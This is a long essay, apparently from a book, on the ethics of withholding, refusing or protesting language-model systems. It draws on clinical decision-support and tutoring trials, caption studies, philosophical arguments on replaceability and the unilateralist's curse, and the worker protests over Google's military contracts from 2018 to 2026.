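Bender rejected search as a use for language models. Someone who asks when a medicine expires cares whether the answer is correct, and a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one. Bender added that a ready-made answer keeps people from comparing sources and making sense of them. Chatbots now often link to the pages they draw on, which weakens the first objection for simple questions, since a user can confirm a train time in seconds. That objection remains strong for a summary of thirty articles, because checking it would mean reading them.

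In the medical talk, a "robo-therapist" fails the same test because a patient cannot verify what it says or correct its biases, while an interface to a database of vetted medical information passes.

These conditions hold up better than the parrot label as models improve, because they depend on what people can check rather than on what a model is. A computer-checked proof easily meets the first condition. In 2023 Bender concluded that vetting synthetic text takes so much time and expertise that the text is almost never useful where the stakes are high. That conclusion will apply to fewer uses as checking becomes quicker and easier, as it has for formal proofs, but it still applies to a discharge summary that a doctor has no time to read.

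## What is lost when a useful system is withheld

A developer who follows Bender's conditions for synthetic text will sometimes withhold a system that would have helped. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who saw him, thought he had a cold. Then a program that checks clinicians' notes with OpenAI's GPT-4o prompted her to examine his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said the child "would have just gone home" without the program.

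### Victims nobody can name

If the developer had withheld the program, the boy would still have had the defect, but nobody would have known that software could have caught it, and his parents would have had no one to complain to. When a system harms somebody, there is usually an identifiable victim, a record of its output and a company to blame. People see only an ordinary illness or a child who is bad at maths when the harm comes from not having a system.

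People who decide whether to release a system therefore hear mostly about the harm caused by releasing a bad one. Drug regulators have the same problem. If they approve a dangerous drug, the injured patients will appear at the hearing, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom learn that it was on the way. Under a rule such as "don't deploy it until someone shows it is harmless", only those who want a change have to prove anything. People who apply this rule treat the present situation as harmless, even though heart defects are being missed in Nairobi.

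In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias called the reversal test. Someone who opposes a change should ask whether the opposite change would be good. For example, a person who objects to putting automatic captions on more websites can consider removing them from the websites that have them. If that also seems bad, the person needs to explain why the present number of captioned websites happens to be the right one. The test only shifts the burden of argument, and there may be an explanation, since people come to depend on what they already have.

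The case against withholding a system is only as strong as the evidence that the system helps, because anyone can invent invisible victims. A company with a worthless product can claim that thousands will suffer without it.

### What trials have measured

Njeri's program, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. The program reads the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

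*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a program called AI Consult. Doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped write it.

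A later trial tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts again judged that the program led to better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

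The raw percentages may be misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the program and 401 saw one without it. If patients at such a clinic are sicker than average, the program will look worse than it is. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the program lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Their central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

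If the central estimate is right, withholding AI Consult from 100,000 patients would cause 500 avoidable treatment failures, but no doctor could identify any of them. A trial with more than 9,000 patients was too small to reliably detect a difference this small, and one of its researchers told NPR that doing so would take about 139,000 people.

The evidence on tutoring is clearer, although the results depend heavily on the tutor's design. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Google's chatbot in some of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked in pairs. The gain was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

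In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let lecturers design AI tools for their own courses. Some built tutors that ask questions before giving answers, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. In exams without AI, the students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than expected from the trial's comparison with other classes and earlier years, with a wide range of uncertainty (0.06 to 0.59).

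### A need and a remedy

In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) acknowledge that people have real and often unmet needs, but argue that this does not make a proposed solution "beneficial, effective, or worth its (not always externalized) costs". They add that anyone who points this out tends to be accused of not caring about the need.

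*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in Turkey in which 839 high school students practised maths with plain GPT-4, with a version instructed to act as a tutor, or without AI. Students with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without help. The tutor version made almost no difference to exam scores. The students given plain GPT-4 would have been better off if their school had withheld it, however badly they needed help with maths.

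A remedy that works may not be the only one. Bender and colleagues made this point about large models and captions, and it can also hold for tutoring. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Most pupils rarely asked the tutor anything. Over a school year, pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about as much as others gain from practising on the same website without AI.

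Penda also had a way to support its clinicians without a language model. Before it used one, it put simple decision trees for some common conditions into its record system. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve care, clinicians' adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%.

When a developer withholds a system, people therefore lose the difference between that system and the best alternative they would otherwise have had. For the Tennessee pupils this difference may be close to nothing. But the alternative has to be one that somebody will actually provide. Penda's decision trees covered too few conditions to help with most cases. A doctor at every desk would be better than either program, but the country has too few doctors to provide that.

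### Captions and "disability dongles"

Disability activists use the term "disability dongle" for a gadget that designers offer disabled people in place of what they asked for, such as a wheelchair that climbs stairs when people wanted a ramp. Bender and Muldowney apply the term to AI products sold as solutions to systemic problems of access. Automatic captions can be an example if a Deaf student asks for a sign language interpreter and the university saves money by installing captioning software instead.

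The 2021 paper expressed doubt that automatic captions would ever be good enough to replace human ones. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, where 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated clips from live American television on a scale of one to seven. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, and others had automatic captions. When both kinds were in time with the sound, broadcast captions scored 5.1 and automatic ones 5.2. With their usual delays, often seven to twelve seconds for broadcast captions and about two for automatic ones, the scores were 3.7 and 4.8.

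A broadcaster that refused automatic captions because it believed human ones were better would now leave many viewers with captions they like less. Most captions of both kinds were poor, though. By a scoring system that British and Canadian regulators use, only 4 of the 70 automatic transcripts and 11 of the 70 broadcast ones counted as good. The viewers also rated their own understanding rather than being tested on it.

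The paper's other point is that some Deaf communities prefer human captions together with an interpreter. A caption study cannot refute this because it concerns what people want. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) also holds that captioning services that involve people remain essential until software is reliable, and tests a compromise in which people correct the software's transcript as it appears.

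For some patients, the alternative to software is no communication support at all. Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* that American hospitals often provide interpreters for patients who sign, but are less likely to provide captions for patients with hearing loss who speak English, although the law requires effective communication with both. They tested live automatic captions in mock appointments between ten such people and a masked "doctor". The participants were satisfied in 22 of 29 appointments, and one said, "I wish all the doctors would have something like this".

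The captioning software got between 13% and 23% of the words wrong, but the participants trusted it in 26 of the 29 appointments. A patient who reads the wrong dose in a fluent caption may not know to ask again, as they would if they had missed the word. This seems a good reason for the doctor to write down doses and drug names, but not to withhold the captions and leave the patient trying to lip-read someone in a surgical mask.

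### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to let harm happen. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people may leave one person to die, but may not drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. One person dies in either case, but the driver kills someone only in the second.

Other philosophers think that allowing harm is in itself no better than causing it. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who comes to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and stands watching. Watching seems just as bad. However, both men want the boy dead, and we may be reacting to that. A developer who withholds a medical program for fear that it will give bad advice does not want anyone to die.

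If causing harm is worse than allowing it, a rule that gives more weight to the harms of building a system is not simply biased towards the status quo, but it still needs a specific weight. Suppose AI Consult prevents six treatment failures per 1,000 patients and causes one, which would fit the trial's central estimate. Someone who thinks causing a failure is five times as bad as allowing one should still want the program, because six outweighs five, but someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should not.

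The developer may not cause that one failure, since a clinician has to act on the advice, but it is still responsible because it sells the advice in the hope that clinicians will take it. Of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed for Agweyu and colleagues, 42 contained advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 cases and followed it only partly in 573.

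Whether withholding merely allows harm depends a good deal on how far the system has got.

A developer who never builds a clinic program clearly allows harm rather than causing it, because the developer has not given anyone a heart defect. The program's benefits are also still guesses, and the engineers may build something better instead. But allowing harm can be seriously wrong when preventing it is easy, as it is for someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond. Running costs can be low, as with AI Consult, whose language model cost four cents per patient. An organisation with a duty of care, such as a health ministry, also has less excuse than a software company, much as a lifeguard has less excuse than a passer-by.

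Once a system has been built, the emissions from training it and any wrong done in collecting its data are in the past, so withholding it prevents only the harms of use. The developer can also find out what the system does, for instance by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, as Penda did. Doctors sometimes stop a drug trial early because the drug is plainly working and they can't justify keeping it from the comparison group. A developer with results like that would need a very good reason to withhold the system. The results for AI Consult are not that strong. They make it reasonable for Penda to keep using the program, but a more cautious clinic would not be negligent if it declined to.

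Jeff McMahan has argued that when someone removes a protection, it matters who provided it and whether it still needs their effort. By that standard, a firm that shuts down its free captioning service is only ceasing to help. But if a university dismissed its human captioners because the service existed, the shutdown leaves its deaf students worse off than if nobody had ever built the software. If the firm advertised the service as a replacement for captioners, it is partly responsible for their situation. It owes the students at least enough notice for the university to hire people again.

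Reliance can also build up unnoticed. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who lean on a program may lose skills, in which case removing it would leave patients with worse care than they had before it was introduced. The earlier Penda study found some evidence of the opposite. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that set it off.

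All this concerns a developer that withholds its own system. A campaigner who persuades a government to ban someone else's system is more like a bystander who holds back a willing rescuer. Most people would say the bystander does harm if the rescue would have worked, so the campaigner needs better evidence than the developer does that the system wouldn't help.

### Two hundred students

Suppose a university has 200 students who need captions. Twenty are deaf and have human captioners. The other 180 are hard of hearing and have no captions. The university considers dismissing the captioners and using software for everyone. The hard-of-hearing students would gain because they can combine imperfect captions with what they hear, but the deaf students would have to rely on the captions alone. The invented numbers below show how many of every 100 lecture hours each student can follow.

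| Students | Number | Now | With software only | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 20 | 90 | 60 | −600 hours |
| Hard of hearing | 180 | 75 | 90 | +2,700 hours |

A cost-benefit view adds up the hours and recommends the switch, which gains 2,100 hours overall and saves money as well.

On a rights view, the university owes each deaf student a fair chance to follow the course, and benefits to other people, however large, do not remove that duty. Because the right is to adequate captions, the university would be wrong to dismiss the captioners but could still use the software.

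Giving priority to the worst off means counting a gain or loss for more when it happens to someone who is badly off. After the switch, the deaf students would be the worst off, at 60 hours. The total gain is 4.5 times the total loss, so the switch is wrong on this view only if an hour lost by a deaf student counts for more than 4.5 hours gained by the others. A stricter version considers only the worst-off group. It rules out the switch because the lowest figure would fall from 75 to 60 hours. It also counts against the present arrangement, in which the hard-of-hearing students are the worst off and could easily be helped.

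The natural answer is to keep the captioners and add the software, which leaves nobody worse off and raises the lowest figure to 90. The rights view and the priority view both favour this, but the cost-benefit view may not. If the 20 deaf students all take different courses, each with 100 hours of lectures, captioners at $100 an hour will cost $200,000. They add 600 hours of understanding to what the software would provide, at about $333 an hour, and on the cost-benefit view the university could probably find a better use for the money. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to keep paying the captioners, and the university could settle that in the students' favour without withholding any software.

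Rights and priority can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose the software company wants to keep recordings of the seminars, including the voices of 2,000 hearing students who never agreed to it. These students are better off than those who need captions, and they would lose little, so the recordings may be acceptable on a priority view as a condition of the service, while a rights view would require the students' consent first.

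In the clinic, the patients who might be harmed also stand to gain. Nobody knows beforehand which patient will get bad advice, so if the program prevents more failures than it causes, every patient can expect to be safer with it. A complaint on behalf of a patient who gets bad advice is therefore weaker than the deaf students' complaint, because the university knows whose captions will get worse.

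Bender and colleagues come closest to the priority view. They wanted researchers to work towards technology whose benefits are evenly spread or go mainly to the most marginalised people. The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone fell short of this, because pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google and Fab AI estimate that a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil equally far below it gained about 0.06. As with neglected languages, a priority view gives no reason to withhold the tool from those who gain most. But it does give the education ministry a reason to ask, before buying more tablets, whether spending the same money on teachers would help the weakest pupils more.

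## Whether refusing matters if someone else will build it

Withholding a harmful system may achieve nothing if a rival releases a similar one a month later. People who work on such systems often give this as their excuse. Their reasoning, the replaceability argument, runs like this:

1. If I refuse to build this system, someone else will build it.
2. Their system will do at least as much harm as mine, and just as soon.
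3. My refusal will have no other good effects.
4. An action is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So it is not wrong for me to build the system.

The argument that it is acceptable to build a system because someone else would build it anyway would also excuse a hired killer whose client could hire someone else. Most people would reject the argument in that case, but it is harder to say which step is false.

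### Is any system inevitable?

In the 2020 talk on systems to refuse, Tatman answered, "No system is inevitable. It must be built." This is true of developers as a whole, since someone has to write a program before anyone can use it. But the first premise is about one person, and each of a hundred engineers may be easy to replace even if the whole group is not. Tatman's statement therefore rules out the excuse for an industry, or for any group large enough to stop a project, but not for a junior engineer in a crowded field. Whether the premise is true for that engineer depends on how many other people have the skill, data and willingness to build the system. Thousands of people could write a spam filter, but if one community holds nearly all the recordings of its language, perhaps nobody else could build a speech recogniser for it.

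The second premise also looks weaker because the replacement may be slower or less able, and would otherwise have been doing something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and the worker's replacement, because a chain of replacements follows. If the engineer who takes the job would otherwise have worked on another surveillance tool, that tool loses an engineer. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability but later decided that it had overstated it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity warned that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis.

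Tatman added that "it is up to us to decide what our labor will support". This claim concerns what people take part in, whatever happens afterwards, so it conflicts with the fourth premise.

### The chemist who needs a job

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job, and his wife has to go out to work, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

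If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, let alone obviously right. Judging only by outcomes leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do".

Williams called the opposing view "negative responsibility". On this view, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so if George refuses, he must answer for the zealous chemist's work. Williams tested this view with a second example, in which soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor called Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the deaths may be an outcome of his refusal, but he has not made the soldiers fire, because they have their own aims. Similarly, an engineer who declines to build a surveillance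 tool does not make a rival firm build it.

Williams thought a person who reasons only from outcomes loses their integrity. George's revulsion at weapons research expresses his belief that the work is wrong. If he weighs it against a salary as just another unpleasant feeling, he has stopped treating it as a moral judgement. This explains why people who refuse a job on principle are often unmoved by the argument that the work will go ahead anyway.

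Williams's appeal to integrity doesn't prove that George should refuse. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps ought to shoot, and integrity looks like a poor reason for letting nineteen more people die. It is a better reason when refusing does little harm to others. A software engineer with two other job offers has a much easier choice than George.

### A hundred bowls of beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defended the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right, but he thought this view excuses less than people suppose. He distinguished the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that someone else will do the thing anyway.

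Glover answered the first of these excuses by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, although nobody can notice the loss of one bean and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody.

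Glover's principle of divisibility says that when a harm comes in degrees, each contributor has done a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. By this principle, if 1,000 people contribute equally to a program that wrongly flags 5,000 phone calls, each is responsible for the equivalent of five calls. Voting is different because only the vote that tips the result changes who wins.

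Divisibility doesn't defeat the replaceability argument, though. If another bandit is waiting to eat any beans I leave, the bowls will be empty whatever I do. Glover also didn't think it helped to ask "what if everyone did that?" He followed David Lyons, who had argued that the answer depends on how fully one describes the action. If the action is "taking a weapons job that an equally good chemist would otherwise take", the outcome is no worse when everyone in that position does it.

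Glover's own reply was that refusing usually has side effects. The chemist could do useful research instead. A refusal on principle may make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues, and the chemist can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job to do it slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of life. Refusals can also spread in what Glover called a spiral, the way selling a currency lowers confidence in it and leads more people to sell. One engineer's refusal may make the next one easier, although nobody can say in advance how many it takes to start a spiral.

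Williams had already considered such effects and doubted that they would change the answer for George, who is too obscure to set an example. Glover accepted that the effects would sometimes be too weak. If a chemist has little standing, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, taking the job may be better on balance. Glover thought that someone who refuses even then preserves their own moral purity but leaves other people worse off, and that we can admire their character and still think they chose wrongly.

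### Putting numbers on a refusal

If only outcomes count, the expected value of refusing is V = pH + D − L, where p is the chance that nobody else builds the system and H is the harm the refuser's version would have done. D is the value of any delay, and L is what people lose if a less careful builder takes over. Both are already weighted by 1 − p, the chance that someone else builds the system, because delay and carelessness matter only in that case.

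Suppose an asylum office plans to use dialect-recognition software until a fixed date five years from now. One firm's program would lead officials to disbelieve 200 truthful applicants a year, or 1,000 in all. A less careful rival's program would lead them to disbelieve 240 a year. The invented figures below compare a market with few rivals and one with many.

| | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
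| Chance that nobody else builds it | 30% | 2% |
| Delay if someone else does | 1 year | 3 months |
| Harm avoided because nobody builds it (pH) | 300 people | 20 people |
| Value of the delay (D) | 140 people | 49 people |
| Extra harm from the less careful rival (L) | 112 people | 186 people |
| Applicants spared by refusing (V) | 328 | −117 |

With few rivals, refusing to build the system has a 70% chance of only delaying it by a year, until a rival builds one. The delay would spare 200 applicants, but the rival's system would wrong 40 more people a year than the original over the remaining four years, so refusing would spare a net 40 people. If no rival appears, refusing would spare 200 people a year for all five years, or 1,000 in total. Weighted by probability, refusing spares 328 people on average.

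With many rivals, refusing leaves 117 more people wronged on average. This is George's situation, and the result depends entirely on the refuser being more careful than the rival. If the rival is equally careful, L is zero and refusing spares 69 people. Every firm can believe that its competitors are worse, but most firms cannot be more careful than all the others, so a firm that wants the contract should distrust its estimate of L.

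The formula leaves out that one refusal can encourage others, which could matter more than everything in the table. It also treats a wrong done by the firm the same as one done by its rival, which Williams objected to.

### Five groups and one mistake

So far, the refuser has known that the system is harmful. But often several groups could release the same system, and each must judge for itself whether it is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a harmful release is then more likely than one might expect, even if everyone means well.

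When several groups can each release a harmful system, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so the risk of release grows with the number of groups. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If there are five groups, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore 41%. For N groups that each have a chance e of making the mistake, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

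The 41% overstates the risk that remains if a group judges the system harmful and holds back, because it includes that group's own chance of releasing it. The chance that any of the other four releases the system is 34%, which leaves a 66% chance that nobody does. In this case the replaceability argument is more often wrong than right. With fifty groups it is nearly always right, because the chance that the other forty-nine all hold back is 0.6%.

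Real groups do not judge independently. If they rely on the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if all five were always right or wrong together, the risk would fall to 10%. Competition raises the risk. A company that expects its rivals to release the system anyway has less reason to hold back, so belief in the replaceability argument helps make it true.

Coordination helps far more than individual caution. If the five groups vote and follow the majority, at least three of them have to be wrong before anyone releases the system, and the chance of that is under 1%. If one group ignores the vote, the chance goes back up to about 10%. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at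 a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups that cannot communicate should each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model with four groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. They call the general rule the principle of conformity.

The unilateralist's curse can also apply to refusal. If a useful project needs all five groups and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. The problem arises when a refuser has a veto, such as the only holder of some essential data. An engineer whom the company can replace has no veto, so the principle of conformity gives that engineer little reason to join the project.

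Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done so would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues respond partly that a fair vote might include the public as well as the officials. When employees object to a secret contract, a fair vote could likewise include the public.

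### What Google's workers stopped in 2018

In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the American defence department for Project Maven, which used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Although the work concerned images rather than language, Tatman cited it as evidence that "coordinated effort gets results". According to The Intercept (2019), the contract became public in March 2018, and several employees resigned. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to withdraw. Google told staff that the project was worth only $9 million, but leaked messages showed executives hoping for $250 million a year. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

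The workers changed the company's course but did not stop Maven. The Intercept obtained an email in which a Google executive said that another company would take over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. By December 2019 that work had reportedly gone to Palantir, a data-analysis company (The Next Web, 2019). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Palantir's version become a permanent programme. Every regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

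For Maven, then, the first premise of the replaceability argument was true, and the delay was probably short. The protest had more effect on Google, which published principles ruling out AI for weapons and stayed wary of defence work for years. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. The value of those years is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much military AI Google would have built in them without the protest, but it is unlikely to be zero, given what the executives hoped to earn.

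### The contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini large language models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal. This time Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Under the agreement, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

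Workers had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, attributed this to layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. Google could also point to its competitors. By May, eight companies had signed agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

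Anthropic had refused the "any lawful purpose" terms. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and xAI then signed, so Anthropic was replaceable, but the deal caused problems for OpenAI. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and the chief executive apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

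This looks like Glover's spiral running downwards. Each company that signs makes the next refusal seem more pointless and more expensive. The careful-builder defence is also weak here, because a careful company makes a difference only if it keeps some control over how its model is used. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports a BBC interview in which Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, said that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles.

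Employees who object still have to decide whether to leave. Woodgate and Day's *The Tech We Won't Build* summarises a discussion about Laura Nolan's resignation, in which some participants thought that organising with colleagues might achieve more than leaving a project to go ahead without you. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, tried both. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she first wrote to her team, asked for a meeting about Google's work for Israel and signed the petition. Her efforts did not change the contracts, and because she worked on electricity grids, her resignation in October took nobody off a military project.

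After leaving, Liguori criticised Google in public despite a lifetime agreement not to. In early November an executive told Google's British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against former employees. The Pentagon still has Gemini, but people who resign from Google in Britain can now explain why with much less fear of a lawsuit.

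## Refusing all large language models or judging each one

Most people who object to language models don't work at an AI company, so they can't resign in protest and can only decide whether to use the models. Some refuse all LLMs, or everything sold as "AI". Others share many of the same objections but judge each system by its purpose, data, costs and ownership.

### Bender and Muldowney against the middle ground

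In their essay of August 2026, Bender and Muldowney call it "untenable" to recognise the harms of these systems while making room for "ethical" or "responsible" use. They list six problems that tend to come up when someone defends that position:

1. Defensiveness: users hear criticism of a system as an accusation that they are bad people.
2. Righteousness: they treat doubts about the product as indifference to people in need.
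3. Whataboutism: they call the critic a hypocrite for flying or eating meat.
4. Tone policing: they warn that a firm stand will put others off, when they may simply be uncomfortable themselves.
5. Wishcasting: they cite scientific results credited to "AI" in fields they don't know, where quite different software may have done the work.
6. Exceptionalism: they say the tools are dangerous for most people but that they themselves use them carefully. Bender and Muldowney ask how they could know.

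Someone could hold the middle position without committing any of these faults of argument. A hospital, for example, might test a model on its own records, publish the errors and restrict the model to one task. Users have some reason to take criticism personally, although Bender and Muldowney say they are not judging users' personal ethics. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, ran an experiment in which participants could destroy other people's earnings. The more someone had relied on an LLM, the more the participants punished them.

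Bender and Muldowney reject the middle ground mainly because they think it requires "carrying water for these clearly bad actors", meaning OpenAI, Google and the other companies pushing AI into everything. This is an objection to the companies, so it may not apply to a model that none of them owns.

Bender and Muldowney's practical advice is also narrower than a refusal of "AI", because they want people to distinguish between the technologies sold under that name. For example, they recommend that researchers and journalists use optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text and works better with a better language model inside it. A chatbot can do the same job, but they deny that this justifies the chatbot. They advise anyone tempted to use one to ask what need it would meet and how else they could meet that need. This is a way of judging each case, though they seem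 confident of the answer.

### A programmer who grants that the systems work

The software developer Tim Bray (2026), in *Can AI Be Made Ethical?*, accepts that an LLM can write good, well-tested code faster than he can. He thinks it was reasonable to dismiss such output as slop in 2025, but that doing so now is "not only wrong but risky". He still declines to use it, for three reasons, and considers what might remove each of them:

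- Developers built the models through "systematic theft" from writers and artists. A royalty scheme might fix this, like the ones that pay musicians when a radio station plays their songs. It would work only if software could tell whose work an answer relied on, and Bray isn't sure that it can.
- The models use too much energy. Bray had hoped that companies could share the cost of training large open models, but then found estimates that answering queries takes 80–90% of the energy. Sharing the training would therefore save at most a fifth. The total might be tolerable if the models catch on only in a few fields, such as programming and mathematics.
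- The models are "tools of class war", because companies want them to replace hundreds of millions of office workers. Bray thinks that only a large political shift could change this.

Bray can't see a path to ethical AI at the moment, but his refusal is provisional. These remedies would change who gets paid, how many people use the models and who holds power, but not how a language model works. Because of his refusal, he expects to spend days writing dull test code that he would like a computer to write.

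Another programmer's essay, *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), goes further. Its writer would probably refuse even an open model that made nobody a profit and was trained only on text whose writers had agreed. This is partly because the writer follows a rule often set for homework, that students may discuss a problem with others but must write their own solutions. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, defend a related argument from Kant, that people have a duty to cultivate their own capacities. Better data or cleaner power would not answer this objection, but the objection applies only to work in which people would otherwise use a skill worth having. It does not apply, for example, to someone who uses a machine to translate a letter from a language they never learned.

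### The call from Dutch universities

In June 2025, Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and other academics sent an *Open Letter* to Dutch universities. They compared AI products to tobacco and petroleum, as products that industries have sold at the public's expense. They asked the universities to resist AI in their own software, ban it in student assignments, stop normalising the industry's hype, protect staff who enforce these rules, and keep scholarly debate free of industry funding.

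Guest, Suarez and colleagues made the case at length later that year in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*, complaining that universities do not consider rejecting AI "a valid position". In Radboud University's *‘Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary’*, van Rooij adds that the AI industry funds much of the academic research on AI, which could distort the findings as tobacco money once did.

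*Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply written with ChatGPT's help, objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use as uncritical. This is a fair complaint about the letter's ban on AI for assignments, which would also stop students who use it critically. But the ban has a good reason: assignments exist to give students practice, so a machine-written essay doesn't help them, however good it is. In the trials of AI tutoring, plain GPT-4 set pupils back, but lecturers' own tools seemed to help. These results support keeping ordinary chatbots out of most assignments, but not keeping every language model out of teaching.

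The letter also says that "reasoned resistance must always be an option". Someone who judges each system separately can also support a right to refuse, which is a much smaller demand than a duty to refuse. According to *Conscience Is Not One-Sided*, a conference of American writing teachers has passed a resolution affirming this right for instructors and students.

### Protest without a clear target

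Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix share many of these objections but think that protest against "AI" backfires. The argument of Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, runs roughly like this:

1. "AI" does not refer to any one thing. People use the word for methods, models, products, data centres and machines that don't yet exist.
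2. Protesters who oppose "AI" treat all of these as one thing. Their posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.
3. AI companies also present AI as a single, powerful and increasingly independent agent. This raises their market value and draws attention away from their own decisions.
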